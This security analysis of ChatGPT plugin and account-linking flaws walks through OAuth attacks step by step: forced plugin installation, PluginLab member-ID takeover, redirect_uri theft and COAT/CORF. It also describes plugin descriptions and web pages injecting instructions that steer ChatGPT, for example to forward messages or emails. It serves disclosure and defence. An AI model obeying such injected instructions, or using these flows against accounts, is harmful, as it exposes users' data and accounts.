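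They revised the taxonomy partly by checking it against real plugins. They downloaded the manifests and API descriptions of the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, and of a few later ones. For each plugin, they listed what it did, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account. If this information suggested that an attack was possible, they installed the plugin in ChatGPT and tested the relevant function. They changed the taxonomy when a suspected attack proved infeasible or they found a new one.

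These are their counts for the goals that involve credentials, account access or one plugin's effect on another.

| Attacker's goal | Plugins with the potential |
| --- | --- |
| Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| Take over the user's account at another service | 27 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
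| Influence what ChatGPT sends to another plugin | 2 |

AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, two plugins for managing remote servers, made the most direct requests for credentials. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its key to their server's list of accepted keys, then asked for the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked for the user's password or private key in the chat. The maker of either plugin, or anyone who broke into the maker's systems, could then have logged in to the user's server. Neither plugin obtained this access through OAuth, so a filter like Rehberger's could have missed both.

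The 27 plugins in the account category pose several kinds of risk. A plugin might send users to a fake login page or to other websites that steal passwords. It might also misuse access that the user had properly granted, for example to GitHub repositories or Spotify playlists. Any plugin with such access could abuse it if its maker were dishonest or an attacker took over its server, even if the code had no flaw.

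An attacker can also get into an account by imitating a plugin the user trusts. The researchers found two plugins called Upskillr in the store with the same code but different hosts, upskillr.ai and bestviewsreviews.com. The plugin's functions matched upskillr.ai's business. The bestviewsreviews.com server did not respond when they tested it, so they could not tell whether anyone meant harm. A plugin called Scraper also appeared twice.

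Plugins could affect one another through their descriptions alone. The researchers enabled Tira, a beauty retailer's plugin, alongside Jio, a third-party plugin that could search the same shop. When they asked ChatGPT to use Tira, it called Jio instead. Expedia's description contained an instruction to use Expedia for every travel question. With two other travel plugins installed, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which plugin the user preferred.

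AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, affected ChatGPT's answers even when nobody was using it. The plugin's own description instructed ChatGPT to reply in English, and once the researchers had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when they wrote in another language. This did little harm, but a plugin might have changed unrelated answers in more important ways.

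The last row of the table is the closest to what Rehberger demonstrated. When a request needs several plugins, such as one to book a flight and one to reserve a hotel, ChatGPT can pass the first plugin's output to the second. The first plugin could alter that data or insert something malicious. The attacker here is the plugin's maker, whereas in Rehberger's attacks WebPilot was benign and the malicious text came from a web page.

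All these counts measure what a plugin could do if its maker were an adversary. The researchers attacked nobody, and they stress that the risky behaviour they saw might come from bugs or poor practice. They considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review, but decided against it because they might harm users by accident. The 27 plugins are about a tenth of the store, but that figure does not measure how many accounts, if any, were taken over.

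OpenAI told the researchers that it appreciated their work but had determined that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put the platform, its users and plugins at risk. One plugin maker told them it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, which alone could fix it but had not.

### What a manifest can and cannot reveal

Rehberger used the `auth` field in plugin manifests to narrow 445 plugins to 51 without installing any, and Iqbal and colleagues used the manifests' descriptions to decide which plugins to try. Some problems are visible in the manifest text, such as Expedia's instruction to use Expedia for everything.

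Whether a web page can abuse a plugin depends mostly on things outside the plugin's manifest. A confirmation step runs on the plugin's server, so Zapier could have added one without changing its manifest. Chat with Code's description did not list the function that did the most damage.

The `auth` field can also be wrong about whether the server requires authentication. In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied 1,038 plugins in the store's final months and could download 368 of their manifests. They sent requests to the plugins' servers from outside ChatGPT, and 173 returned valid data. Of these, 141 had declared that they required no authentication, so their manifests were accurate, and the data may not have been sensitive. Another 24 returned data even though their manifests declared authentication. The remaining 8 returned data once the researchers attached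 a token they had found in the manifest.

A server that rejected all of Yan and colleagues' requests could still be vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery. Unlike those requests, a forged call comes from ChatGPT and carries the user's own token. To test how Chat with Code would respond to a forged call, Rehberger had to link a GitHub account and let ChatGPT read a malicious page.

Even a thorough test covers a plugin's server only as it was that day. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after approval, but developers ran their own servers and could change the code at any time. Reviewers have a similar problem with ChatGPT's current apps. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) found in *Confused ChatGPT* that some apps assemble their messages to the model while running, often from content on the developer's server, so a reviewer who checks an app before publication cannot know what it will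 send.

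## Installing an attacker's plugin on someone else's ChatGPT account

Rehberger's attacks worked only on people who had already chosen a plugin with access to their accounts. Salt Labs found a way to install a plugin on someone's ChatGPT account without their consent. The attacker wrote the plugin and sent the victim a link to ChatGPT's website. If the victim was logged in and clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin without a confirmation prompt.

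The flaw was in ChatGPT itself and was the first of three that Salt Labs published on 13 March 2024. The other two let an attacker take over users' plugin accounts. One was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, and the other was a missing redirect_uri check in Charts by Kesem AI and other plugins.

### One click to install

Carmel (2024) writes in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* that many OAuth developers don't protect against links that connect someone to the attacker's own account, because they see no security issue in them. That is understandable, since the attacker seems only to be giving away access to their own account.

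In ChatGPT, however, completing the OAuth exchange also installed a plugin. Suppose the attacker has made a plugin called Tidy Notes and runs its authorization server. The attack follows the eight steps that linked Dana's account to Codebarn, except that the attacker goes through the first four himself.

1. Logged in to his own ChatGPT account, the attacker starts to install Tidy Notes. ChatGPT sends his browser to the Tidy Notes authorization server (steps 1 and 2).
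2. He approves the request there (step 3).
3. His server creates a code, `c-27be`, and replies with a redirect to `chat.example/aip/plugin-6620/callback?code=c-27be`, plus a state value (step 4). He stops his browser from following the redirect and copies the address.
4. He sends the address to Dana. She clicks it while logged in to ChatGPT, so her browser delivers the code along with her cookies (step 5).
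5. ChatGPT treats this as the end of an installation that Dana started. Its server exchanges the code for an access token at the attacker's server (steps 6 and 7), and Tidy Notes is now on her account.

Dana never sees a consent page, because the attacker already consented in his own browser at step 3. Checking the link first wouldn't have helped her, since it leads to ChatGPT.

An authorization code normally expires quickly and works only once, but the server that issued it enforces those rules, so an attacker who runs the server could accept the same code from many victims. Or he could make a different code for each victim. His server would then issue each one a different token, and ChatGPT would attach that token to every later request from that victim, showing the attacker whose messages he was reading. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the only user identifiers OpenAI gave plugins lasted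 no more than a day, but separate tokens would have let the attacker recognize a victim after that.

Accounts differ on whether the victim had to click a link. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* suggests that the flaw could have made a click unnecessary, but Carmel and SC Media both describe the victim clicking. In practice the difference may be small. Hardt (2012) notes in *OAuth 2.0*, the protocol's specification, that an attacker can deliver this kind of address through a redirect as well as a link. Dana might then have visited an unrelated page that redirected her browser to the ChatGPT address.

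### What the attacker could collect

Carmel's attacker writes a plugin with instructions for ChatGPT to forward almost any chat data to it. The description for Tidy Notes might include an instruction to save every message the user writes. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a plugin's API description could also request the user's entire query when a few keywords would be enough.

Some plugins in OpenAI's store already received conversations this way as part of their advertised purpose. PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, and Reflect Notes let users reflect on theirs. When Iqbal and colleagues tried PDF Exporter, ChatGPT sent it the conversation, including the user's credentials. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its API description to keep such information out. Reflect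 Notes claimed end-to-end encryption, but they saw it receive an unencrypted conversation. They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data.

These cases show that ChatGPT would send a conversation, including any passwords in it, to a plugin that requested it, so Carmel's claim about the impact is plausible. They don't show that either plugin misused the data.

The attacker would still have depended on ChatGPT to send the victim's messages to the plugin. The installation used ordinary web code and would have worked each time, but ChatGPT would forward messages only if it followed the plugin's description. According to an MIT Sloan user guide, ChatGPT might not use a plugin even when the user had enabled it. Carmel accordingly writes that messages "may be" forwarded, but SecurityWeek overstates the risk by reporting that any message the victim typed would reach the plugin.

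Carmel also refers only to new messages. The attacker probably couldn't have read Dana's earlier conversations, because the model composed each call from the current conversation. The attacker didn't get her ChatGPT password or the ability to log in as her.

The attacker might still have got one of Dana's emails if she had also enabled Zapier. Tidy Notes could have responded to an ordinary request with an instruction to find her latest email and save it as a note. This would be Rehberger's attack without the web page, with the attacker's own plugin both supplying the instructions and receiving the email. Carmel doesn't describe this combination, and Zapier's confirmation step would have made it harder by then, but not every plugin had one.

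### Installed, but perhaps not switched on

Users normally had to enable a plugin after installing it, which they did in a Plugins menu, according to the MIT Sloan guide. Apidog's *The Open API is set as the Standard for ChatGPT Plugins*, which paraphrases OpenAI's March 2023 documentation, adds that ChatGPT would not use a plugin by default.

If that also applied to a plugin installed through the attacker's link, Tidy Notes would not have received Dana's messages until she switched it on. Carmel writes that ChatGPT could interact with the plugin as soon as it had the code, but doesn't mention the menu. It remains unclear whether a new plugin came switched on in the user's next conversation. If it did, the flaw was much more serious, because a single click would expose what Dana wrote next without her also having to pick an unfamiliar plugin from a menu.

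An attacker could have made that second mistake more likely by imitating a plugin Dana already used. OpenAI's store allowed two plugins named Upskillr, and a second plugin named Kayak in her menu might not have looked suspicious.

The attacker also needed a plugin that ChatGPT would install for strangers. According to Apidog, a developer could at first share an unreviewed plugin with only 15 other developers. OpenAI may have relaxed this by June 2023, when Salt Labs found the flaw, and Carmel doesn't say whether ChatGPT applied any such limit to someone who followed a callback link. The attacker could have avoided the limit by getting Tidy Notes through OpenAI's review. That doesn't seem very hard, since the store accepted PDF Exporter and Reflect Notes, whose stated purpose was to receive conversations.

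The attacker could also have done this without writing a plugin and getting it through review. The missing check was in ChatGPT, so a link that tied Dana to his account at a legitimate plugin, such as Codebarn's, should have worked too. But he would have received only what Dana chose to save through that plugin.

### How state would have blocked the link

The state value exists to prevent this attack. Hardt requires the client to protect its callback address against CSRF and recommends using state to do so.

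Suppose ChatGPT had checked a random state value against the user's session. When the attacker starts his installation, ChatGPT generates `s-3Hm9` and records it for his session. The link he sends Dana contains `s-3Hm9`. When she opens it, ChatGPT finds no installation in progress in her session and rejects the request. If she is installing another plugin at that moment, her session holds a different value, and ChatGPT still rejects the request.

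The value has to be unpredictable and tied to the session. If ChatGPT doesn't check whose session a value belongs to, the attacker can use his own, even if it is random. He can also get past that check if the values are predictable, by working out Dana's and putting it in the link. Hardt sets the maximum acceptable chance of a correct guess at 2<sup>-128</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>38</sup>.

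ChatGPT's state parameter was predictable. Carmel first writes that ChatGPT didn't check that the user had started the installation, then adds in a note that it did have a state parameter, but the value wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, gave TechTarget the same explanation.

A predictable value doesn't fully explain the flaw, because Dana had not started an installation and her session should have held no value for a guess to match. Presumably ChatGPT either calculated the expected value from something predictable or never compared the value with a record of installations she had started. Carmel doesn't explain how OpenAI produced the value.

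Simpler CSRF defences would not have worked here. ChatGPT could not just turn away requests that came from another website, because in a normal installation the browser also arrives from another website, the plugin's. *Mitigating CSRF attacks on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect* (2018) gives this as the reason why, of the usual defences, only a secret value suits OAuth. It also cites a study of 405 websites that used OAuth, in which 61% had no protection against CSRF. Of the sites that did support state, 55% were still vulnerable because they misused it. OpenAI's mistake was therefore an old and common one. (Academic researchers who examined account linking across many platforms also reported a missing state value.)

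*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, allows an alternative called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client makes up a secret for each attempt. At step 2 it sends the authorization server, through the browser, a hash of the secret, from which nobody can recover the secret itself. At step 6 it sends the secret, and the server issues a token only if the secret matches the hash. With an honest plugin this would stop the attack, because the code belongs to the attacker's attempt and ChatGPT would have no matching secret for Dana. But the authorization server does the comparison, and the attacker owns Tidy Notes's server. He could announce that it supports PKCE and have it accept anything, so ChatGPT had to do the check itself for plugins by unknown developers.

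A confirmation page at the end would also have helped, because Dana could have declined to install Tidy Notes.

### No part for the model

The language model had no role in the installation. Dana's browser sent the code to ChatGPT's web server, which requested the token from the attacker's server in the direct call that *OAuth via different website* describes. The model received no information about Tidy Notes until ChatGPT added the plugin's description to a conversation, after the plugin was already on Dana's account.

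OpenAI had to fix the installation flaw in its web code. The flaw would have remained even if the model never followed instructions from web pages. A filter for hostile prompts would not have helped either, because the attacker's link contains no prompt. A model that better resisted instructions in plugin descriptions could have limited what the attacker collected after the installation.

### Disclosure and sources

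Carmel gives these dates for the three findings.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 June 2023 | Salt Labs discovers the flaw in ChatGPT |
| 10 July 2023 | Salt Labs sends OpenAI the technical details |
| September 2023 | Salt Labs discovers the flaws at PluginLab and Kesem AI and reports them to both |
| 27 February 2024 | With all three companies' fixes in place, Salt Labs sends them a draft of its post |
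| 13 March 2024 | Salt publishes the post and a press release |

OpenAI stopped new plugin installations and conversations six days after the post disclosed the flaws, as *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* records. OpenAI had already opened the GPT Store by then, and the timing doesn't suggest that the post caused the shutdown.

The exact date of OpenAI's fix is not public. SecurityWeek reports only that the companies released patches in the months after the discoveries. A Kesem AI installation link in Carmel's post offers a small clue, because its state value has the format of a randomly generated identifier. If Salt Labs captured the link when it found that flaw, OpenAI may have replaced the guessable value by September 2023. The format alone can't confirm that ChatGPT tied the value to a session.

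Salt Security (2024) said it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws. Balmas told TechTarget that exploitation was possible but "very theoretical", though he expected attackers to manage it eventually. Salt's lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a forged installation would have looked to Salt like any other, and OpenAI was much better placed to search for them. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's questions.

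Nearly everything public about the ChatGPT flaw comes from Salt, which sells API security. Its press release follows the findings with a 400% increase in attackers targeting its customers and a product that it says can block them. Salt had a commercial reason to make the flaws sound serious, and the trade press relied on its account without reporting any independent tests. The mechanism is still credible, because Hardt described the same attack more than a decade earlier and Carmel sets out the steps in enough detail for a specialist to follow. Salt's account of the impact deserves more caution, because it leaves out the Plugins menu.

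## Account takeover through AskTheCode and Charts by Kesem AI

The other two flaws Salt Labs published were on plugin makers' servers, and each let an attacker use a plugin as another user. With AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about code on GitHub, an attacker who knew only a victim's email address could read the victim's private code. With Charts by Kesem AI, the attacker had to get the victim to click a link.

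### The account in the middle

When Dana installed AskTheCode, the plugin created an account for her, asked for access to her GitHub account and stored the resulting credentials. It then issued a code to ChatGPT, as in step 4 of the Codebarn example, and ChatGPT exchanged the code for an AskTheCode token.

The attack targeted the AskTheCode account that connected ChatGPT to GitHub. An attacker who controlled it never saw Dana's GitHub credentials, but he could get AskTheCode to use them for him. He could do only what the plugin could do at GitHub. Carmel demonstrated that an attacker could read a file in a private repository, and SC Media's *ChatGPT 0 click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* adds that such files might include private keys.

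SecurityWeek reports that the attacker could take control of the victim's GitHub account, which Carmel did not demonstrate. The article also names PluginLab as the developer of AskTheCode, but PluginLab only supplied the framework. Salt Security's publicity encouraged the first mistake by listing control of an organization's accounts on third-party websites among the possible consequences.

### A code for any member

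According to Product Hunt's *PluginLab*, PluginLab sat between ChatGPT and a plugin's own API and handled tasks such as user logins for the plugin's maker. When a user installed a plugin, their browser requested a code from PluginLab's authorization server. The request contained the member ID for the user's account, and the server returned a code for that account. The server did not check that the request came from the account's owner, so anyone could send another user's member ID and get a code for that user's account.

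The attacker still needed Dana's member ID, which was the SHA-1 hash of her email address. SHA-1 is a public function that turns any text into a fixed-length string, and it always gives the same result for the same text. An attacker who knows `dana@mail.example` can therefore run SHA-1 on it and get her ID. A hash is easy to mistake for a secret because it looks random and there is no practical way to calculate the original text from it.

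A hash is no harder to guess than the text it was computed from, and email addresses are not secret. Programmers' addresses are often especially easy to find because Git, the system that stores code on GitHub, records one with every change. A newer hash function would not have helped, because the attacker could have run it too. An attacker with no particular target could have hashed a long list of addresses and tried each result.

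Another PluginLab endpoint also returned the ID to anyone who supplied the email address, for no reason that Carmel could see. The endpoint's name suggests that it emailed login codes to users, so calling it, unlike calculating the hash, might have left a puzzling message in Dana's inbox.

The full attack goes as follows, with invented values.

1. The attacker calculates the SHA-1 hash of Dana's email address.
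2. He logs in to his own ChatGPT account and starts to install AskTheCode. ChatGPT records the state `s-6Vn4` for his session.
3. His browser prepares to ask PluginLab's server for a code. He intercepts the request and replaces his own member ID with Dana's.
4. The server returns `c-58ea`, a code for Dana's AskTheCode account.
5. His browser delivers `c-58ea` and `s-6Vn4` to ChatGPT.
6. ChatGPT exchanges the code for a token and stores the token with the attacker's ChatGPT account.
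7. The attacker asks for a list of all the private repositories. ChatGPT calls AskTheCode with the token, AskTheCode gets the list from GitHub with Dana's stored credentials, and ChatGPT displays it to him.

The state matches, and ChatGPT has no way to know whose account the code should open.

Dana did not have to click anything, so being careful with links would not have protected her. Normally, a server identifies the person requesting a code by the login in their browser. PluginLab's server didn't require a login, so the attacker could do everything from his own machine. The attack relied on the GitHub access Dana had approved when she installed AskTheCode, perhaps months earlier. She probably wouldn't have noticed the theft, since nothing changed in her ChatGPT account and the requests to GitHub came from AskTheCode as usual.

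PluginLab told Salt Labs and its own users that it had investigated and found no compromised user data. PluginLab was better placed than Salt to know, because the requests went to its server. In the statement that Carmel quotes, the company doesn't explain how it checked.

### A code sent to the wrong address

Charts by Kesem AI had a different fault. Its server did identify the user, through a Google, Microsoft or email login, but it sent the code to whatever redirect_uri was in the link.

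Suppose Codebarn's server has the same flaw and, like Kesem AI's, issues a code to a logged-in user without asking for consent again. The link that opens Codebarn's page at step 3 then looks something like this:

`codebarn.example/login?client_id=chatgpt&redirect_uri=chat.example/aip/plugin-4471/callback&state=s-2Rt6`

The attacker needs to change only one part of it.

1. He starts to install the Codebarn plugin on his own ChatGPT account and copies the link above, which contains the state for his session.
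2. He replaces the redirect_uri with `thief.example`, a server he controls, and sends the link to Dana.
3. Dana clicks it. Her browser opens Codebarn's site, where she is logged in, and Codebarn creates the code `c-40dd` for her account.
4. Codebarn redirects her browser to `thief.example?code=c-40dd`, so the code reaches the attacker's server.
5. In his own browser, the attacker opens ChatGPT's normal callback address with `c-40dd` and `s-2Rt6` attached.
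6. ChatGPT exchanges the code, and the attacker can now use Dana's Codebarn account from his own ChatGPT account.

This attack needs a click from Dana because Codebarn issues a code for whichever account is logged in on the browser that opens the link. If the attacker opened the altered link himself, he would get a code for his own account. One click is enough to send the request from Dana's browser. If she were logged out, she would presumably have to log in first, but on Codebarn's real page, where only the long address would look wrong.

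Salt Labs found the same flaw in other plugins, which Carmel doesn't name. Some plugins checked only the domain of the `redirect_uri`. An attacker could get around this by keeping ChatGPT's domain and changing the path to that of their own plugin, for instance from `plugin-4471` to `plugin-6620`, the Tidy Notes plugin from the installation attack. The address would pass Codebarn's check, and Codebarn would send Dana's code there. Carmel leaves out the next step, but ChatGPT would presumably have treated the code as one from Tidy Notes and sent it to the attacker's server to exchange. A proper state check in ChatGPT should have stopped this, because Dana had not started to install Tidy Notes, but ChatGPT's state value was guessable when Salt Labs began its research.

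A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin ID for Oauth improvements*, suggests why some makers might have checked only the domain. ChatGPT's redirect_uri contained a randomly generated plugin ID, which the developer said OpenAI did not share. Login services require a list of exact addresses in advance, so the developer had trouble setting one up. Someone replied that the team had just released changes to address some of this.

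### OpenAI's example had the same flaw

The correct check was published before Salt Labs found the flaw at Kesem AI. *oauth-security-topics* (June 2023), a draft from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, required authorization servers to compare redirect addresses as exact strings, except for port numbers in apps on the user's own device. Lodderstedt and colleagues kept this requirement in the final version. The rule would block both `thief.example` and the altered path.

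A plugin maker who followed OpenAI's example might never have come across the rule. *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*, a Japanese blog post about the plugin documentation, reproduces OpenAI's sample code for a to-do plugin with OAuth. The sample takes the redirect_uri from the incoming request, adds a code, which is `abc123` for every user, and displays the result as a link marked "Click to authorize". It never checks the address. The sample therefore has the same flaw as Kesem AI, except that Dana would have had to click this link as well as the attacker's.

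OpenAI presented the sample as a simple illustration unfit for production, and there is no evidence that Kesem AI copied it. But a developer could easily replace the obviously fake code with a real one and leave the redirect unchanged, because the plugin would still work.

Carmel complained that OpenAI's documentation explained the process without focusing on security, and asked for a sentence about checking the redirect_uri. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication*, which covers the successor to plugins, requires the state parameter but contains no such sentence. However, OpenAI's current guide tells developers to add ChatGPT's exact redirect address to their server's list of allowed addresses.

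### What the attacker stole was a code

SC Media says the attacker obtains an "OAuth token" in both attacks and forwards it to ChatGPT, but in Carmel's account the attacker obtains a code. The confusion is understandable, because Carmel tells readers to treat codes and tokens as the same in his post.

The attacker could use a token immediately, but he can't exchange a code without the client secret, so he has to get ChatGPT to do it. Both attacks therefore end with him finishing a plugin installation on his own ChatGPT account.

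In practice the line is less clear. In the forum thread *Creating oAuth Login Flow*, a developer trying to get a plugin login to work had entered "1234" as a dummy client secret. If a real plugin used a secret like that, an attacker could guess it and exchange a stolen code himself. The Kesem AI code in Carmel's post also begins with the characters that open a JSON Web Token, a signed format that services often use for access tokens. If Kesem AI accepted that value directly as proof of login, the attacker would not have needed an exchange, and SC Media's word would be roughly right. Carmel doesn't address this, but does note that the attacker could talk to AskTheCode without going through ChatGPT. Carmel doesn't explain how the attacker would get the token this requires.

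The distinction also affects which defences work. ChatGPT now uses PKCE, which would protect a code that leaked from an installation Dana had started. It would not stop the altered link, because the attacker copies that link from his own installation. The link contains the hash of a secret that ChatGPT generated for his attempt, so Dana's code becomes tied to that attempt, and ChatGPT supplies the secret when he finishes. PKCE would not stop the AskTheCode attack either. It can establish that the same client session started and finished the process, but in both attacks that session is the attacker's.

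### One framework or many servers

| | AskTheCode | Charts by Kesem AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check | Whether the person requesting a code owned the account | Whether the code was going to ChatGPT's address for the plugin |
| What the attacker needed | The victim's email address | A way to send the victim a link |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing after installing the plugin | Click the link while logged in |
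| Location of the flaw | PluginLab's server, which many plugins used | Kesem AI's server, with similar flaws on other makers' servers |
| Fix | Issue a code only to the logged-in owner of the account | Compare the whole redirect_uri with the registered one |

The last row gives the fixes that follow from the causes. Carmel reports that both companies fixed their flaws but not what they changed.

The PluginLab flaw was the more dangerous of the two. An attacker could have automated it for many email addresses, while the Kesem AI attack required each victim to click a link. The PluginLab flaw also affected dozens of plugins, according to Carmel, including ScholarAI and ShowNotes. Because the member ID depended only on the email address, Dana's ID was presumably the same at all of them. The harm would have depended on what each plugin held, and few held anything as valuable as private code.

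A random member ID would have made the attack harder without fixing the flaw. The other endpoint would still have returned the ID, and IDs tend to turn up in logs and web addresses because people don't treat them as passwords. To fix the flaw, the server had to take the user's identity from the login. OpenAI's current guide has a similar rule for plugins that report which account a user has connected. These plugins must identify the account from the credentials in the request, without asking the caller for a user ID, and must not build IDs from email addresses. OpenAI introduced these requirements to help ChatGPT tell a user's accounts apart, but they would also rule out both of PluginLab's mistakes.

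The shared framework made repairs easier because PluginLab could protect every plugin that relied on it by correcting its own server. AskTheCode's developer didn't have to do anything. Kesem AI's fix protected only Kesem AI, so each of the other makers with the same flaw had to learn about it and change its own server. There is no public record of how many did.

This makes it hard to fault plugin makers for using PluginLab. OpenAI now strongly recommends using an established identity provider instead of writing a login system from scratch, which is sensible because a specialist is less likely to forget the redirect_uri check. But PluginLab was new, and plugin makers had little way to judge whether its logins were secure.

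### What was specific to AI

In both thefts, the attacker got the code from an ordinary web server, without involving a language model. The same mistakes would have exposed accounts at a photo-printing site, and they are still common elsewhere. Snyk's *1 Click, Zero Permission* (2026) describes one-click account takeovers in open-source projects and login libraries, caused by OAuth mistakes such as predictable state values and hard-coded secret keys.

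ChatGPT did create the rush to build these servers. At first, OpenAI did not allow plugins with user logins into its store, according to the Japanese blog post. When Rehberger downloaded the store's metadata in 2023, 51 plugins supported OAuth. PluginLab advertised on Product Hunt that developers could "Launch ChatGPT Plugins in minutes", and in *Introducting Github, Gitlab and Microsoft OAuth for plugins* it offered a GitHub login they could configure in a few minutes. One plugin maker wrote in *[Plugin Monetization with no code]*, another forum thread, that the first paying subscriber arrived ten minutes after following PluginLab's setup.

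OpenAI left user authentication to plugin developers, and Iqbal and colleagues judged OpenAI's review process to be weak. A developer could therefore very quickly release a plugin that held users' GitHub credentials, without anyone who understood OAuth having checked it. Fast development alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, and a ready-made login can be safer than a homemade one.

ChatGPT also made the stolen access convenient to use. The attacker didn't need to learn AskTheCode's API, because the model chose the calls. He could ask in plain English for the private repositories, then ask which files contained passwords. This would have saved an unskilled attacker some work, but someone who wanted to search hundreds of accounts would probably have written a script to contact the plugin directly.

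## Account-linking flaws across many platforms

ChatGPT was one of many platforms where outside developers could add apps and users could link their accounts to those apps. Luo and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Samsung Research America, examined 18 of these platforms, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and Microsoft Power Automate. On 16 of them, a malicious app could tamper with users' links to legitimate apps.

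The research began at Samsung, which had studied the problem in its voice assistant, Bixby, as early as 2019. The team presented its findings at Black Hat, a security conference, in 2024 and published the full paper at USENIX Security in August 2025.

PluginLab and Kesem AI put their users at risk through mistakes on their own servers. In the account-linking attacks, the flaw is in the platform, so an attacker can gain access to a victim's account even if the app that holds the victim's data does everything correctly.

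### Keeping track of the app

At step 6 of the linking process, a platform with hundreds of apps has to keep track of which app the user was linking, because the authorization code doesn't indicate who issued it.

Suppose Dana has linked her Codebarn account to Hub, a hypothetical platform. Luo and colleagues found that platforms commonly tracked the app in one of two ways. Some recorded it with the state value, so Hub would note that `s-7Kq2` belongs to Dana's session and to Codebarn. Others gave each app its own redirect_uri, such as `hub.example/codebarn/callback`, and identified the app by the address where the browser arrived.

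Both methods work only if every app is honest. The state identifies only the app that Dana started to link, and that app's server can redirect her browser to another app's server before the browser returns to Hub. The redirect_uri is also unreliable, because a malicious server can send her browser back to a different app's address.

### COAT: stealing a code meant for another app

Cross-app OAuth account takeover (COAT) works on platforms that rely on the state alone. The attack goes as follows, with invented values.

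1. The attacker registers an app called Tidy Notes at Hub and runs its authorization server. He also starts to link Codebarn to his own Hub account, so that he can copy the link that opens Codebarn's consent page.
2. Dana starts to link Tidy Notes. Hub generates the state `s-4Wd8`, records it for her session and for Tidy Notes, and sends her browser to the Tidy Notes server.
3. The Tidy Notes server redirects her browser to Codebarn's server. It uses the link the attacker copied, but with Dana's state, `s-4Wd8`, in place of his.
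4. Codebarn's server checks the request. The client ID is Hub's and the redirect_uri is correct, so it creates a code for Dana's account, `c-92aa`.
5. Her browser delivers `c-92aa` and `s-4Wd8` to Hub, where the state matches her session.
6. Hub looks up `s-4Wd8`, finds Tidy Notes, and sends `c-92aa` to the Tidy Notes server to exchange it for a token. The attacker now has Dana's code.
7. He uses her code to finish linking Codebarn to his own Hub account, as in the attack on Charts by Kesem AI.

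Both of OAuth's standard checks succeed here, Codebarn's check of the redirect_uri at step 4 and Hub's check of the state at step 5. Codebarn can't prevent the attack, because the request it receives looks the same as one from a user who really is linking Codebarn.

Dana might notice a Codebarn consent page while linking Tidy Notes, but many authorization servers, including those of Microsoft, GitHub and Dropbox, don't ask for consent again once a user has approved a client. On some servers, a setting in the link controls whether the page appears, and the attacker can change it because his server writes the link. The researchers confirmed that this worked at GitHub, Dropbox and Xiaomi.

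### CORF: linking the attacker's account to the victim

Cross-app OAuth request forgery (CORF) works on platforms that identify the app by the callback address.

1. The attacker starts to link his own Codebarn account at Hub and stops before his browser delivers the code, `c-15be`.
2. Dana starts to link Tidy Notes, and Hub generates the state `s-8Pz1` for her session.
3. The Tidy Notes server sends her browser back to Hub, but to Codebarn's callback address, with `c-15be` and `s-8Pz1` attached.
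4. The state matches. Hub works out from the address that the code is Codebarn's and exchanges it at Codebarn's server.
5. Hub stores a token for the attacker's Codebarn account with Dana's Hub account. If she had already linked her own Codebarn account, the new token replaces hers.

From then on, whatever Dana saves to Codebarn through Hub goes to the attacker. Hub checks the state, but the attack works because a state issued for linking one app is also valid for every other app. A missing state check would have the same effect.

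CORF happens while the user is linking an app, and leaves them connected to the wrong account. Unlike Rehberger's similarly named cross-plugin request forgery, it needs neither a prompt nor a model.

Luo and colleagues consider CORF the less serious of their two attacks because the attacker has to wait for the victim to send something. The attack can still expose a lot if the app syncs notes or calendars. In a smart home, it can also stop people from controlling their own devices, because the platform has replaced their account with the attacker's. Most of the platforms neither notified users of the replacement nor displayed it.

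### Why PKCE doesn't help

Three of the platforms supported PKCE, which ties a code to one linking attempt, but it stops neither attack.

In COAT, the attacker copies a link from his own account-linking attempt. His server then sends Dana's browser to Codebarn with that link, so Codebarn ties her authorization code to his attempt, as with the altered link to Charts by Kesem AI.

In CORF, the attacker needs a code that fits Dana's attempt. When she starts to link Tidy Notes, his server receives the hash of Hub's secret for that attempt. He uses the hash to request a code for his own Codebarn account and sends the code back through her browser. Hub then supplies the secret, which matches the hash. PKCE does make CORF a little harder, because the attacker can't prepare the code in advance.

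### Checking the app in both places

Hub can fix this by giving each app a unique ID and putting it in both the state record and the redirect_uri. When a browser arrives with a code, Hub would compare the two IDs before forwarding the code.

In both COAT and CORF, Dana's browser arrives at Codebarn's address with a state that Hub issued for Tidy Notes, so this comparison fails and Hub stops.

In COAT, the attacker could try to make the IDs match by putting the Tidy Notes address in the link to Codebarn's server. Codebarn should reject that address because it isn't the one registered for Codebarn, but a server like Kesem AI's, which skipped this check, would accept it. The defence still depends on each app's maker checking the redirect_uri.

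How hard the change is depends on the platform's existing design. If each app already has its own address, the platform only has to update its own software, but if all apps share one address, each app's maker has to add a new address to the list its server allows. Enforcing the new addresses immediately would break every app whose maker had not yet updated that list.

For the transition, Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms protect each app as soon as its maker has switched. For apps that haven't switched, platforms can show an extra consent page, which relies on users to refuse a malicious app. The page has to appear before the platform sends the code, since refusing afterwards would be too late.

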